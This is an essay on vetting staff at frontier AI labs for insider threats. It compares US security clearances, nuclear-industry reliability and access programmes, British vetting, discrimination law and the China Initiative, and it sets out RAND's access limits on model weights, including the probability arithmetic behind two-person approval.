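| Her parents are retired; her father worked for the state railway | Neither has a government post now | China seeks US technology and could put pressure on them |
| She video-calls them every week and visits every other year | She disclosed all of it | The contact is neither casual nor infrequent |
| She has an American husband, a daughter and a house in Oakland | These are deep ties to the US | Officials may not think them enough |
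| She has $3,000 in a Chinese bank account | It is too small to give anyone leverage | Little |
| She still has an expired Chinese passport | She declared it and has not used it since she became a citizen | Little |
| A recruiter for a Chinese talent programme wrote to her | She told the security team the same day | Somebody in China has noticed her work |

Zhao should have little trouble with Guideline C. Guideline B is much harder to satisfy, as two appeals from February 2026 suggest. In *ISCR Case No. 24-02470* (2026), the applicant's wife was a naturalised citizen with parents, aunts and cousins in China. She had cut her calls to her parents from every week or two to about once a month because she feared her husband would lose his job. A judge accepted that the contact was minimal and granted the clearance.

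The appeal board reversed the judge's decision. It reasoned that the calls had changed because of the application, but the relationship had not changed. It held that anyone with relatives in a hostile country bears a "very heavy burden", and that the judge had not explained how the couple's US citizenship, $400,000 in American assets and twelve-year-old son met it. Zhao has a similar life in California, but her case involves her own parents.

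The applicant in *ISCR Case No. 22-02603* (2026) was an American by birth, in his twenties, who had grown up in Taiwan. His retired parents still lived there, and he phoned his mother every week. The board reversed his clearance too. It gave little weight to his parents' obscurity and treated his close relationship with them as the source of the risk. Both men lost because of their ties, and the board did not find that either had done anything disloyal. It wrote in both cases that the applicant's "conduct and character are not an issue", because even an unimpeachable person might put a relative's safety first.

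Other applicants with links to China have succeeded. In *ISCR Case No. 08-06473* (2011), a judge cleared a man with business contacts, an old friend and a small bank account there. In *ISCR Case No. 25-00122* (June 2026), another judge cleared a Spanish-born professor who had founded two companies with Chinese former students. By then one of the students had left the first company, and the other had reduced the professor's role in the second. The professor also resigned from two advisory boards linked to the Spanish government shortly after his hearing. People can leave a board or sell shares, but Zhao can't do anything comparable about her parents.

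If officials contested her application, Zhao would probably lose. Published decisions can't show how likely officials are to contest it, because candidates they clear without a dispute never reach a judge. Under SEAD 4, an adjudicator may also recommend approval with an exception when a specific risk is serious but manageable. For example, Zhao could be allowed to run tests on the model but not to copy its weights.

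### The Human Reliability Program

The Energy Department goes further for people who work with nuclear explosives or with enough plutonium or enriched uranium to make one. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2026), they first need a Q clearance, the department's highest. They must also pass a supervisor's review, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a review of their security file every year. They take random drug and alcohol tests at least once a year, and some also undergo a counterintelligence evaluation that may include a polygraph. The Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?* adds that their psychological evaluation includes a formal test every third year.

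The programme looks for unreliability of any kind. Supervisors report recurring money problems, deceit, hostility towards colleagues and signs of unusual stress, and participants must report worrying behaviour in one another. At an AI lab, this might work better than questions about foreign relatives for catching an employee like the ByteDance intern, whose alleged motive was anger over computing resources. The programme also covers people who know the weaknesses in the protection of nuclear shipments. Their nearest equivalents at a lab are the security staff.

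Copying the programme would strain a lab's culture. Participants must tell a designated doctor or psychologist at once about any condition that needs medication or treatment, and nobody who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years can take part. Employees who fear for their jobs may put off treatment, which could make the lab's staff less reliable.

Supporters of clearances often cite nuclear work as their model, where people in some jobs have their lives examined every year. Before managers add a job to that programme, they must consider whether limiting what the person can do, through tighter physical or administrative controls, would make this unnecessary, and adopt those controls where practicable.

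### From warnings to proposals

Calls for government involvement increased in 2024. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, investigated security at leading labs in coordination with the State Department. Its founders told The Washington Times (2024) that staff took laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work on models. They also relayed an account of a lab security official who was sure China had stolen nothing, because no Chinese model of similar quality had appeared on public leaderboards. This was poor reasoning, since a spy has good reason not to publish what he steals. But the founders gave no documented case to support their own claim that foreigners were stealing American work "on a routine basis", and the State Department said the firm's assessment did not necessarily represent the government's views.

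That same month Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting that AI would soon decide the balance of power between states. He wanted researchers to undergo intense vetting, hold security clearances and work in secure facilities, and he thought labs could not withstand foreign intelligence services without government help. His proposal depends on his forecast. If model weights are as important as nuclear secrets, it is hard to object to treating lab staff like nuclear workers, but someone who expects AI to develop more slowly or have less military importance has less reason to accept these measures.

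Gekker and colleagues take a more moderate position in their agenda. Under their approach, the government could extend formal clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or it could run selected parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance. They call such arrangements "clearance-like". They also ask for repeat checks when someone gains more access, and warn that heavy restrictions could slow research and put off talented people. The experts who ranked their proposals placed government background checks tenth for cost-effectiveness and outside the top ten for importance, well below sharing information about incidents.

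Congress has moved in a similar direction. ClearanceJobs describes a provision of the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers clearance adjudications and insider threats as well as the protection of model weights. Some senators have instead called for barring Chinese citizens from the Energy Department's national laboratories. A citizenship bar is simpler to administer than a clearance but much cruder, because it would exclude a Chinese doctoral student with no official contacts and admit an American in debt to a foreign businessman.

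### June 2026

The US government tried several approaches within a month. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Just Security, citing The Information, reports that officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models. Industry opposition kept the idea out of the order.

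Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set out a voluntary alternative that created no new clearance. It directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" within 120 days. The partnerships may include sharing intelligence about threats, joint exercises and "assisting with personnel vetting". That last phrase does not specify who would do the checks, which employees they would cover, or whether a lab could keep someone whom officials advised against.

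On 12 June, according to Just Security, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign person in the United States. US export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign staff's access. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after negotiations, but only for those two models.

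Clearance rules would have divided Anthropic's staff quite differently from the export rules. The export rules' definition of "foreign person" excludes citizens and permanent residents, so the letter would not have affected Zhao, but a clearance adjudicator might refuse her. A permanent resident from Canada could also have kept working under the letter, though she ordinarily could not get a clearance. A French colleague on a work visa lost access overnight, whatever her history. The episode helps the case for some kind of individual check, because a lab that could show which foreign employees it had examined could have offered an alternative to shutting them all out.

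### Do clearances fit AI labs?

Most model weights are not classified. The executive order that governs classification allows information to be classified only if the government owns it, controls it or commissioned it, and weights that a company trains for its own products ordinarily meet none of these conditions. Supporters can reply that SEAD 4 already applies to "sensitive positions", whose holders could do material damage to national security whether or not they see classified information.

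An engineer who guards a frontier model's weights seems to match that description. But the position must also be in a federal agency or support one, which excludes most of a lab's commercial work. Congress would probably have to pass a law to make checks compulsory for the people who do that work.

Citizenship is a harder problem, because clearances are generally restricted to US citizens. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that this excludes a significant portion of the AI experts in America. Agencies can give foreigners with rare expertise limited access to particular secrets, but only as an exception. Labs recruit heavily abroad, and a rule that only cleared staff may access frontier weights would shut out their foreign employees almost as completely as the ban that officials reportedly dropped.

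Supporters of clearance-like checks answer that the government could examine non-citizens without issuing them a clearance, and could limit the checks to the few people able to copy weights or switch off a model's safeguards. This version of the proposal is better, but American investigators still can't easily interview a candidate's former neighbours in Chengdu or rely on records that the Chinese government controls.

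LawAI reports that a Secret clearance typically takes several months and Top Secret access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to over a year. Contested cases take longer. The young man with parents in Taiwan applied in connection with an internship in the summer of 2022 and got his final answer in February 2026. A lab can't leave a safety tester idle for that long while it prepares a release.

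To speed up clearances, LawAI suggests hiring more investigators, using interim clearances more widely and clearing a reserve of experts before a crisis. Its proposals are for temporary government service, but a lab could similarly start checks when it makes a job offer, well before the new employee needs access to the weights. NSPM-11 also orders work on a reserve of outside AI experts, though it does not guarantee them clearances. The drawback of interim clearances is that they give people access before their checks are finished.

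LawAI adds that the rules on drug use may deter experts from places such as Silicon Valley. Officials can weigh past use in context, and LawAI recommends shorter look-back periods for people who pose little risk.

A clearance also tests loyalty only to the United States. It would not catch an evaluator swayed by his company shares, or an employee who secretly passes plans to American officials. Delaney and colleagues warn that even an organisation with world-class personnel security would find it difficult to catch foreign agents.

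The process could be unfair to the people it examines, particularly if losing a clearance ended their careers in frontier AI. Courts defer heavily to the government on these decisions, and the appeal board cites a "strong presumption" against granting a clearance. Supporters can reasonably reply that Zhao would at least receive written reasons and could take her case to a judge, while a lab that turned her down after a private check would probably not have to offer her either.

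## The case for vetting individuals without excluding nationalities

Officials would probably refuse Zhao a clearance because her parents live in Chengdu, even though she filled in her forms honestly and reported the recruiter who wrote to her. People who favour individual vetting think this wastes a good safety researcher. They might ask questions because of her birthplace, but they would base their decision on her conduct, her contacts and how easily someone could pressure her. They would check her more closely than an accountant because she can access the model weights.

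Supporters of clearances also want to examine individuals, and they look for much the same warning signs. The two sides disagree mainly about non-citizens, whom the clearance system largely excludes, and about doubtful cases, which it decides against the applicant.

### The Just Security proposal

Just Security published a detailed version of this view after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026. The argument starts from the export rules behind the letter. To comply with those rules, defence contractors and chip makers have for decades written "technology control plans", which specify who may see which technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, staff screening, training and self-evaluation.

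A defence contractor can log who opened which file, but an AI lab would have to change this part of the usual plan because its models can produce controlled information that was never in a file. For example, a tester who asks an unreleased model about nerve agents may get an answer that export law covers. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what employees type into internal models and what the models produce.

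The checks would depend on a person's access. Most employees would need only an immigration status check and a search for their names on government lists. People who use unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous skills in biology or hacking, would also undergo a review of their "substantive contacts" with certain countries. The term comes from the US rules on arms exports and covers regular travel, continuing contact with a country's agents or nationals, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk.

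The few people who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest checks. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, and the lab would weigh their foreign ties and finances using factors adapted from SEAD 4. Because the level of vetting would depend on access, an engineer from Ohio who can copy the weights would be examined more closely, including about his debts, than an accountant from Shenzhen, who would face little more than a name check.

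To make individual vetting workable, Just Security asks Congress to override California's disclosure rules for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs. It also asks the government to provide the vetting help it offered in its June memorandum.

A lab would still need an export licence for some foreign employees. It would apply for each person separately, attach a résumé, and keep the employee away from the controlled work until officials decided. There are exceptions for nationals of partner countries but not for those of China, the largest source of elite foreign-trained AI researchers. Under the arms export rules, the US has a policy of denying all licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security accepts that labs may have to keep them out of some tests designed to draw weapons information from a model.

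The article's subtitle is "Security Without Exclusion", so accepting that some jobs must exclude people by nationality is a significant concession. Existing law requires this exclusion, and it would affect few jobs. But those jobs are in safety testing, so a Chinese biologist could work on the model's commercial features and yet be barred from checking whether the model helps people make pathogens.

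The review of contacts could also bring back a nationality bar. Almost anyone who grew up in China has "continuing contact" with Chinese nationals, including family, so treating such contact as disqualifying would exclude nearly all of them. The scheme works only if reviewers can accept contact like Zhao's weekly calls to a retired railway worker, a judgement that the clearance appeal board overruled in similar cases. Just Security also doesn't describe any way for an employee to challenge a refusal.

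### What the labs do now

Anthropic told the *Financial Times* that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. Before its shares began trading in November 2026, the company warned investors that it had been a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected more of them. It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

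Excluding applicants by nationality would do little to reduce these dangers. An applicant with a false identity can claim to be American, as the North Korean IT workers did, and a competitor can pressure an employee of any nationality.

OpenAI has hired from the CIA. In August 2025 it made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Constantin describes turnstiles and "tented spaces" that close off parts of OpenAI's offices.

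Anthropic and OpenAI are quickly expanding their counterintelligence work. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from Revelio Labs, which tracks employment data, showing that Anthropic hired 33 people for this work in 2026 up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before. Revelio presumably infers these roles from job titles and descriptions, so the trend is more reliable than the exact counts.

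Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) compares two OpenAI job adverts for insider risk investigators. In early 2024 the company sought someone with three years' experience, for up to $275,000 a year. It is now advertising for a senior investigator with at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, for up to $500,000 plus shares. A clearance may help an investigator receive secret warnings from the government. But few foreigners can get one, so a company with many foreign employees is choosing the people who investigate them from a group that includes few foreigners.

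Neither company appears to have published the rules it applies. Outsiders don't know which jobs require extra checks, which ties count against a candidate, how many people the companies have turned down, or whether a rejected employee can appeal. Just Security notes that company-level figures on foreign staff aren't public either. So outsiders can't tell whether the labs already vet people individually or quietly avoid hiring people from certain countries for certain jobs.

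Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs should at least summarise their background checks for high-risk roles and report breaches of security rules. They would also count a low number of flagged employees, combined with thorough vetting, as evidence that the risk is under control. However, a low number could also result from checks that miss people they should flag.

It is also unclear how much the government already helps technology companies guard against foreign spies. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Nvidia spying allegations test Washington’s defenses against tech espionage* that military investigators say they are helping, but some executives describe the help as often one-sided.

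### How nuclear plants vet their own staff

American nuclear power plants have vetted their own workers for decades outside the security clearance system. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, published the vetting rule in 1991 and tightened the checks after the attacks of September 2001, according to NRC's *Access Authorization Programs*. Anyone who wants to enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort must pass these checks. The current rule, eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*, also covers the officials who grant access and people who could affect a plant's safety through a computer, even remotely.

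The applicant must consent in writing. The operator then verifies her identity, asks employers about the past three years, reviews her credit and criminal records, and speaks to referees who are neither close relatives nor members of her household. She takes drug and alcohol tests and a psychological test. She also has a clinical interview if her test results are worrying or the job is critical to the plant.

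Contractors may carry out parts of the investigation, but only a reviewing official who works for the operator can grant access. Employees must report arrests and worrying behaviour by colleagues, and supervisors review each person every year. The operator repeats the credit and criminal checks at least every five years, or at least every three for security managers, network administrators and people who approve others' access. At a lab, this principle would put the security team among the most closely checked employees.

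If the operator refuses an applicant, it must tell her why, let her submit more information, and arrange an impartial internal review by managers. She has no access in the meantime. If she asks in writing, she can see the information behind the decision, though the operator may hide the names of sources.

If one plant refuses someone access, other plants are not allowed to let her into protected areas, even with an escort, until she has passed the full process. A similar register shared by AI companies would stop someone whom OpenAI had rejected from trying again at Anthropic. It would also make a mistaken refusal much more harmful to the applicant, since only a handful of companies do this work.

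The rule does not require citizenship, though the operator checks a foreign applicant's immigration status. If someone who has lived abroad has less than seven years of American credit history, the operator must try to get financial information from the other country and record its attempts. This applies equally to an American who has just returned from a decade in Singapore.

AI labs could not copy the nuclear plants' vetting programme unchanged. Its listed checks don't include relatives or contacts abroad, since the operators' main worry is sabotage. Congress has also given the plants access to FBI criminal records through fingerprints, and no comparable law exists for AI labs. But the programme weakens the objection that private vetting cannot work if candidates may see what investigators find. Nuclear operators routinely share their findings, although these are mostly credit reports and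 references, and an intelligence service would be far more reluctant to share its own.

British vetting is closer to the American clearance system because the government runs it, but citizenship matters less. Some posts are open only to British nationals. For others, officials mainly want to know whether the applicant has lived in the country long enough for them to check her history, though they still consider foreign ties. They normally expect about three years' residence for a counter-terrorist check, five for a security check and ten for developed vetting. Developed vetting is the most intrusive of the three and includes a long interview and a review of the applicant's finances. Existing staff and contractors who lose their clearance can appeal within the organisation and then to an independent panel. New recruits generally cannot appeal to the panel.

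| System | Role of nationality | Who decides | Challenge to a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US security clearance | Citizens, with rare exceptions | Federal officials | Hearing and appeal for contractors' staff |
| US nuclear plant access | Open to foreign nationals | The plant's operator | Independent review by management |
| British vetting | Some posts reserved; residence matters for most | Government officials | Internal appeal, then a panel for existing staff |
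| Just Security's proposal | Open, apart from work that export rules close | The lab, with government advice | None described |

### What US law lets an employer ask

A private lab that vets people in the United States must obey discrimination law, which treats national origin and immigration status separately. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits companies with 15 or more employees from discriminating by national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act also bars most employers from discriminating by citizenship status when hiring or firing, but this protection covers only citizens, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents. An engineer on a temporary work visa can therefore complain about discrimination by national origin, but not about discrimination by citizenship status.

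A lab that refused to hire Chinese nationals would be on weaker legal ground than one that refused everyone on a work visa, even though the second policy would exclude far more people. This is because the first policy singles out a national origin almost openly.

The lab can ask any candidate whether she may legally work in the country and whether she will need a visa. It can ask about citizenship or immigration status to work out whether it needs an export licence, as long as it doesn't use the answer to impose needless burdens. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department found that its export checks had imposed such burdens on permanent residents.

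A lab can also ask everyone in a sensitive job about outside income, debts, recent travel and dealings with foreign officials. It would run into legal trouble if it asked only candidates with Chinese names, or treated a consulting job in Shanghai as worse than the same job in Paris without being able to explain why. Even a question put to everyone can be unlawful if it screens out one national group and has too little to do with the job. Huxiu reports that security officers have recommended lie detector tests, but a 1988 federal law stops most private employers from using them on applicants, whatever their origin.

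Both statutes have exceptions for national security. Under Title VII, an employer may reject someone who hasn't met a security requirement that a federal statute or executive order imposes on the job. The immigration law allows an employer to require citizenship when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract demands it. Both exceptions depend on a requirement from the government, so a lab can't invoke them just because it believes its model weights are extremely dangerous.

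Suppose Zhao's lab took her off work on the model weights because her parents live in Chengdu. She could argue that this was discrimination by national origin, and the lab might struggle to show that it wasn't. If the work fell under a classified contract and officials refused her a clearance for the same reason, the lab could lawfully keep her off it. Labs therefore have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to want officials to make these decisions. The informal recommendations described in Just Security may not count as a government requirement. If they don't, a lab that followed one would bear the legal risk itself.

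### The cost of exclusion

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the US were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. Just Security cites this estimate and a finding by the think tank MacroPolo that 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier.

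These numbers overstate how many people a ban would remove. "Foreign-born" includes naturalised citizens such as Zhao, and "foreign-educated" includes Americans who studied at Oxford. Conference authors also aren't a sample of lab employees. But the figures show that labs recruit from a field where most people have foreign backgrounds, so even a narrow ban could remove colleagues who would be hard to replace.

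The best evidence of what happens when the government scrutinises one group of researchers comes from universities. In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to stop economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against two dozen. Law360's *'Overheated'* found that the overwhelming majority of the academics charged were prosecuted over paperwork errors or alleged false statements, and that more cases had ended in dismissal than in conviction.

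Many of the cases collapsed quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) reports that prosecutors dropped five over two days in July 2021, and that in September a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee accused of hiding a post in China. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, but by then his laboratory had closed. He said he and his family had gone through "a living hell" for 371 days, according to Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart* (2022).

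Thomas (2022) reported that a judge had acquitted Franklin Tao, a chemist in Kansas, of defrauding two federal agencies. His conviction for a false statement stood until an appeals court overturned it in 2024.

The initiative also had successes. A jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal aviation secrets, and another convicted Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard, of lying about his links to a Chinese talent programme. The Justice Department dropped the initiative's name in February 2022.

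Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the US. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 percent now wanted to avoid applying for them. But 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

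The survey probably exaggerates the damage. It had no national list from which to draw a random sample, and the study warns that people upset by the initiative may have been more likely to respond. It is also much easier to think about leaving than to leave. But the study also tracked departures, using the addresses on 2.3 million scientific papers. By 2018, early-career scientists were already returning to China at four to five times the rate of 2005–2010. By 2021, outside the life sciences, the rate had reached five to six times. So the initiative may have sped up a movement that better funding and jobs in China had begun long before. Still, far more scientists stayed than left.

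Among surveyed scientists who planned to avoid federal grants, 84 percent said they feared legal trouble if they made a mistake on a form. Although the China Initiative did not ban Chinese scientists from anything, it punished people for failing to disclose much the same contacts that a lab would ask about in individual vetting. Employees will hide a consulting job or a cousin in the army if they have seen a colleague lose her career over an honest omission. A lab that wants full answers would do well to let people correct a form without penalty and to reserve dismissal for deliberate lies.

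Pressure on Chinese researchers has grown again. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor, told a panel in June 2026 that the US was in "an era of China Initiative 2.0" and that most investigations had not yet moved towards charges (Samson, 2026, *Trump's crackdown on Chinese researchers is China Initiative 2.0, lawyers say*). In August, members of Congress took up a bill to bar nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba from every US national laboratory (Kredo, 2026, *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs*).

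### Wen Ho Lee and Qian Xuesen

Wen Ho Lee was born in Taiwan, became a US citizen in 1974 and wrote code for simulating nuclear weapons at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In the mid-1990s American officials concluded that China had obtained details of the W88, an advanced warhead, and they suspected Lee. Investigators had some specific grounds, because Lee had visited Beijing in the 1980s and had not reported that Chinese weapons scientists came to his hotel room. But Robert Vrooman, who had led counterintelligence at Los Alamos, later said that Lee's ethnicity had been a major factor in the suspicion.

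The FBI opened a full investigation in 1996 but did not search Lee's office computer until 1999. It then found that he had moved large amounts of weapons code to an unsecured network and copied much of it onto portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences, none of which was espionage, and he spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling defence information. The judge released him and apologised for how the government had treated him.

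Lee broke important rules, and investigators never recovered some of the tapes, though people usually tell this story as one of prejudice. Investigators spent almost three years trying to determine whether he was a Chinese spy while evidence of a real security breach was on a laboratory computer. If they had started with his conduct, they could have found the copying sooner and spared him an accusation they never proved.

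Qian Xuesen's case did more harm to the United States. Qian came from China as a student in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California and worked on rockets for the US military during the Second World War. He applied for American citizenship in 1949. The next year officials withdrew his clearance, alleging that he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, the authorities detained him, then restricted his movements for five years. They let him go in 1955, during negotiations over Americans held in China. Dan Kimball, a former senior Navy official who knew him, called the government's treatment of him "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Qian went on to lead the development of China's missiles.

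No nationality ban applied to Qian, though opponents of such bans often cite his case. He held clearances for years as a Chinese citizen and lost them when officials judged him individually, based on his past friends and meetings. His case is therefore a warning about careless vetting as well as about exclusion. A restrictionist could answer that the US should never have let him work on its rockets. Excluding him would have kept some knowledge from China, but the US would have had to do without one of its best rocket scientists during a war.

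After 1950, the authorities who detained Qian could confiscate his papers but not what he knew. Similarly, when an AI lab pushes out a foreign researcher, it keeps its model weights, but she takes her knowledge of its training methods to her next employer.

### Records in a hostile state

People who would restrict foreign staff raise a serious objection that a lab can't keep a promise to vet everyone if vetting depends on a person's history and a hostile government controls the records. Private firms that try to investigate those histories take risks themselves. In March 2023, Chinese police raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American company that runs background checks, and detained five of its employees.

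How much the missing records matter depends on what they would have shown. Old school and police files help to establish that a candidate is who she claims to be, and the fake applicants at Anthropic show why a lab needs to know that. Those files would be much less useful for finding a spy, because they wouldn't show that an intelligence service had recruited her. An American whom China recruited in Virginia would have a clean record as well. Linwei Ding's warning signs, such as his second job and the company he founded in Shanghai, appeared years after Google hired him, so even complete records of his youth would not have revealed what he was doing in 2023.

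The gap also depends on where a person has lived, which her passport may not show. Zhao has fourteen years of American employers, neighbours, bank statements and tax returns. A US citizen who has just come home after ten years in Shanghai may be harder to check than her. A residence rule like Britain's would treat the two consistently. The restrictionist is right that a lab has little to check for a graduate who arrived from Beijing last year. The lab could start him on work that doesn't require access to the weights and vet him again once he has a longer record. This would delay him, but he could keep his job and perhaps earn more access.

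Vetting does least to answer the part of the objection about pressure on relatives. However long Zhao has lived in California, Chinese officials can still find her parents. But a nationality bar would also handle this risk badly, because it would miss Zhao, who is an American, and exclude a Chinese citizen whose entire family has moved to Vancouver. A bar on anyone with close relatives in hostile states would be more accurate, but it would exclude a great many citizens as well as foreigners. Whether that would be worth it depends partly on how often such pressure turns people into spies. In the meantime, a lab that keeps Zhao can make it safe for her to report a threat and arrange her access so that she could not hand over the weights on her own.

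## The case for limiting access instead of judging loyalty

A lab that employs Zhao can check her contacts and finances, but it can't know what she would do if an official threatened her parents. She may not know either. Some people argue that if nobody can judge loyalty reliably, labs should rely less on judging their staff and organise work so that one disloyal person can do little harm.

Limits on access work regardless of a person's motive. A rule that nobody may change training code on their own would constrain an angry intern as much as a recruited spy. RAND points out that measures against insiders also hinder outsiders who have taken over an employee's account.

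Because the same limits apply to everyone, the lab doesn't have to decide whether weekly calls to Chengdu are dangerous. The limits may also make employees safer. If Zhao can't copy the model weights by herself, officials have less to gain by threatening her family.

### How much a smaller group helps

Suppose each employee independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal. This figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. The chance that all *n* employees are loyal is then 0.999ⁿ, so the chance that at least one is disloyal is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

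If 1,000 people can copy the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them is disloyal. With 50 people, the chance falls to 4.9%. To get the same result by vetting all 1,000, the lab would have to screen out 19 of every 20 disloyal people.

Two-person approval, which requires a second authorised person to consent to a sensitive action, reduces the risk further because a thief would need a disloyal colleague. If each of 50 people independently has a 0.1% chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least two are disloyal is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰ − 50 × 0.001 × 0.999⁴⁹, or about 0.12%.

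| People with access | Chance of at least one disloyal person | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Two-person approval helps much more in a small group. Among 1,000 people it cuts the risk by a little more than half, but among 50 it cuts the risk by a factor of about 40. The benefit also depends on the assumed rate of disloyalty. If each person had a 1% chance of being disloyal, a group of 50 would have a 39% chance of including at least one disloyal person and a 9% chance of including at least two.

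### Relatives and recruited colleagues

The calculation assumes that one person's disloyalty doesn't make anyone else's more likely, which is often wrong. The three engineers charged over Iran, for example, include a married couple. Suppose two of the 50 are married, and that if either is disloyal, there is a 50% chance that the other is too. The chance that both are disloyal is then half of 0.1%, or 0.05%, compared with 0.0001% if their loyalties were independent. The couple raises the group's chance of having two disloyal members from 0.12% to about 0.17%.

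Recruitment matters even more. If a lone disloyal employee has a one-in-ten chance of winning over a colleague, the chance of two disloyal people among the 50 rises to about 0.6%, five times the original figure. A foreign service might also recruit several people separately. If only 50 people can reach the weights, the service can concentrate on them, so each person's risk of being recruited may rise as the group shrinks.

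A lab can reduce these risks by choosing approvers from different teams and not letting relatives approve each other's requests. But to do this it has to know who is related to whom, so limiting access instead of judging loyalty still requires some of the information that vetting collects.

### RAND's limits on model weights

RAND's recommendations become much stricter at SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders. At SL2, the whole development team working on a model may have access to its weights. At SL3, the lab keeps the weights in a few central places, and most authorised staff use software that lets them run or train the model without reading the weights directly.

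RAND suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and only 20 may make copies. The fewer people who have access, the fewer who could steal the weights or be useful to a foreign service that pressured them.

Two-person approval protects against sabotage as well as theft. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive code, and security staff review sensitive actions before they happen. Copying the full weights, for example to set up a new data centre, needs the consent of several people, including a senior executive. SL4 adds a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that controls access to the weights, so other staff have time to notice and object.

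Limits on how much data can leave the network rely on model weights being large. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to move a one-terabyte model. RAND advises a wide safety margin because part of a model may be enough to be dangerous, but even a tenth of the model would take her about eight years.

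Logs reduce the risk that a theft goes unnoticed, as Linwei Ding's uploads at Google did for months. They help only if somebody reads them, and the reader should be someone other than the person whose actions they record. At SL3, staff check samples of the logs, and software flags unusual activity.

| Level | People | Approval | Data leaving | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Relevant groups of employees | No special rule | Staff keep sensitive data on company systems | Record who opened the weights and when |
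| SL2 | The relevant development team | No special rule | Weights stay on servers, not laptops | Staff can add entries but not edit them |
| SL3 | At most 100, 50 or 20, depending on the kind of access | Two people for sensitive code; several for a full copy | Caps on some routes | People and software review activity |
| SL4 | SL3 ceilings | At least 24 hours' delay for some changes | Hardware caps on every continuous connection | Hardware prevents editing |
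| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone | Several people approve anything leaving an isolated network | At most 50 gigabytes a month from that network | SL4 protections |

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about some of these measures. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a lab cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. Some considered output caps extremely useful and easy to live with, while others considered them ineffective and very disruptive.

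Limiting access would also make some safety research harder. RAND notes that popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gives users full access to the weights and so doesn't meet the SL3 standard. A lab that adopted the standard would have to rebuild these tools or move the researchers to an isolated network so that they could keep studying whether the model is safe.

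RAND recommends vetting staff as well as limiting their access. At SL3, it recommends background checks for all employees, and extensive screening every six months for those who can reach the weights or other sensitive systems. At SL4, it recommends that people with direct access go through something like the US military's reliability programme for nuclear weapons staff. In practice, the choice is how much to rely on each method.

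### Need-to-know compartments

Training methods need different protection because they are small enough to explain in a conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five security levels to such ideas. It reports that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that learned a lab's methods could therefore save years of work without stealing a model.

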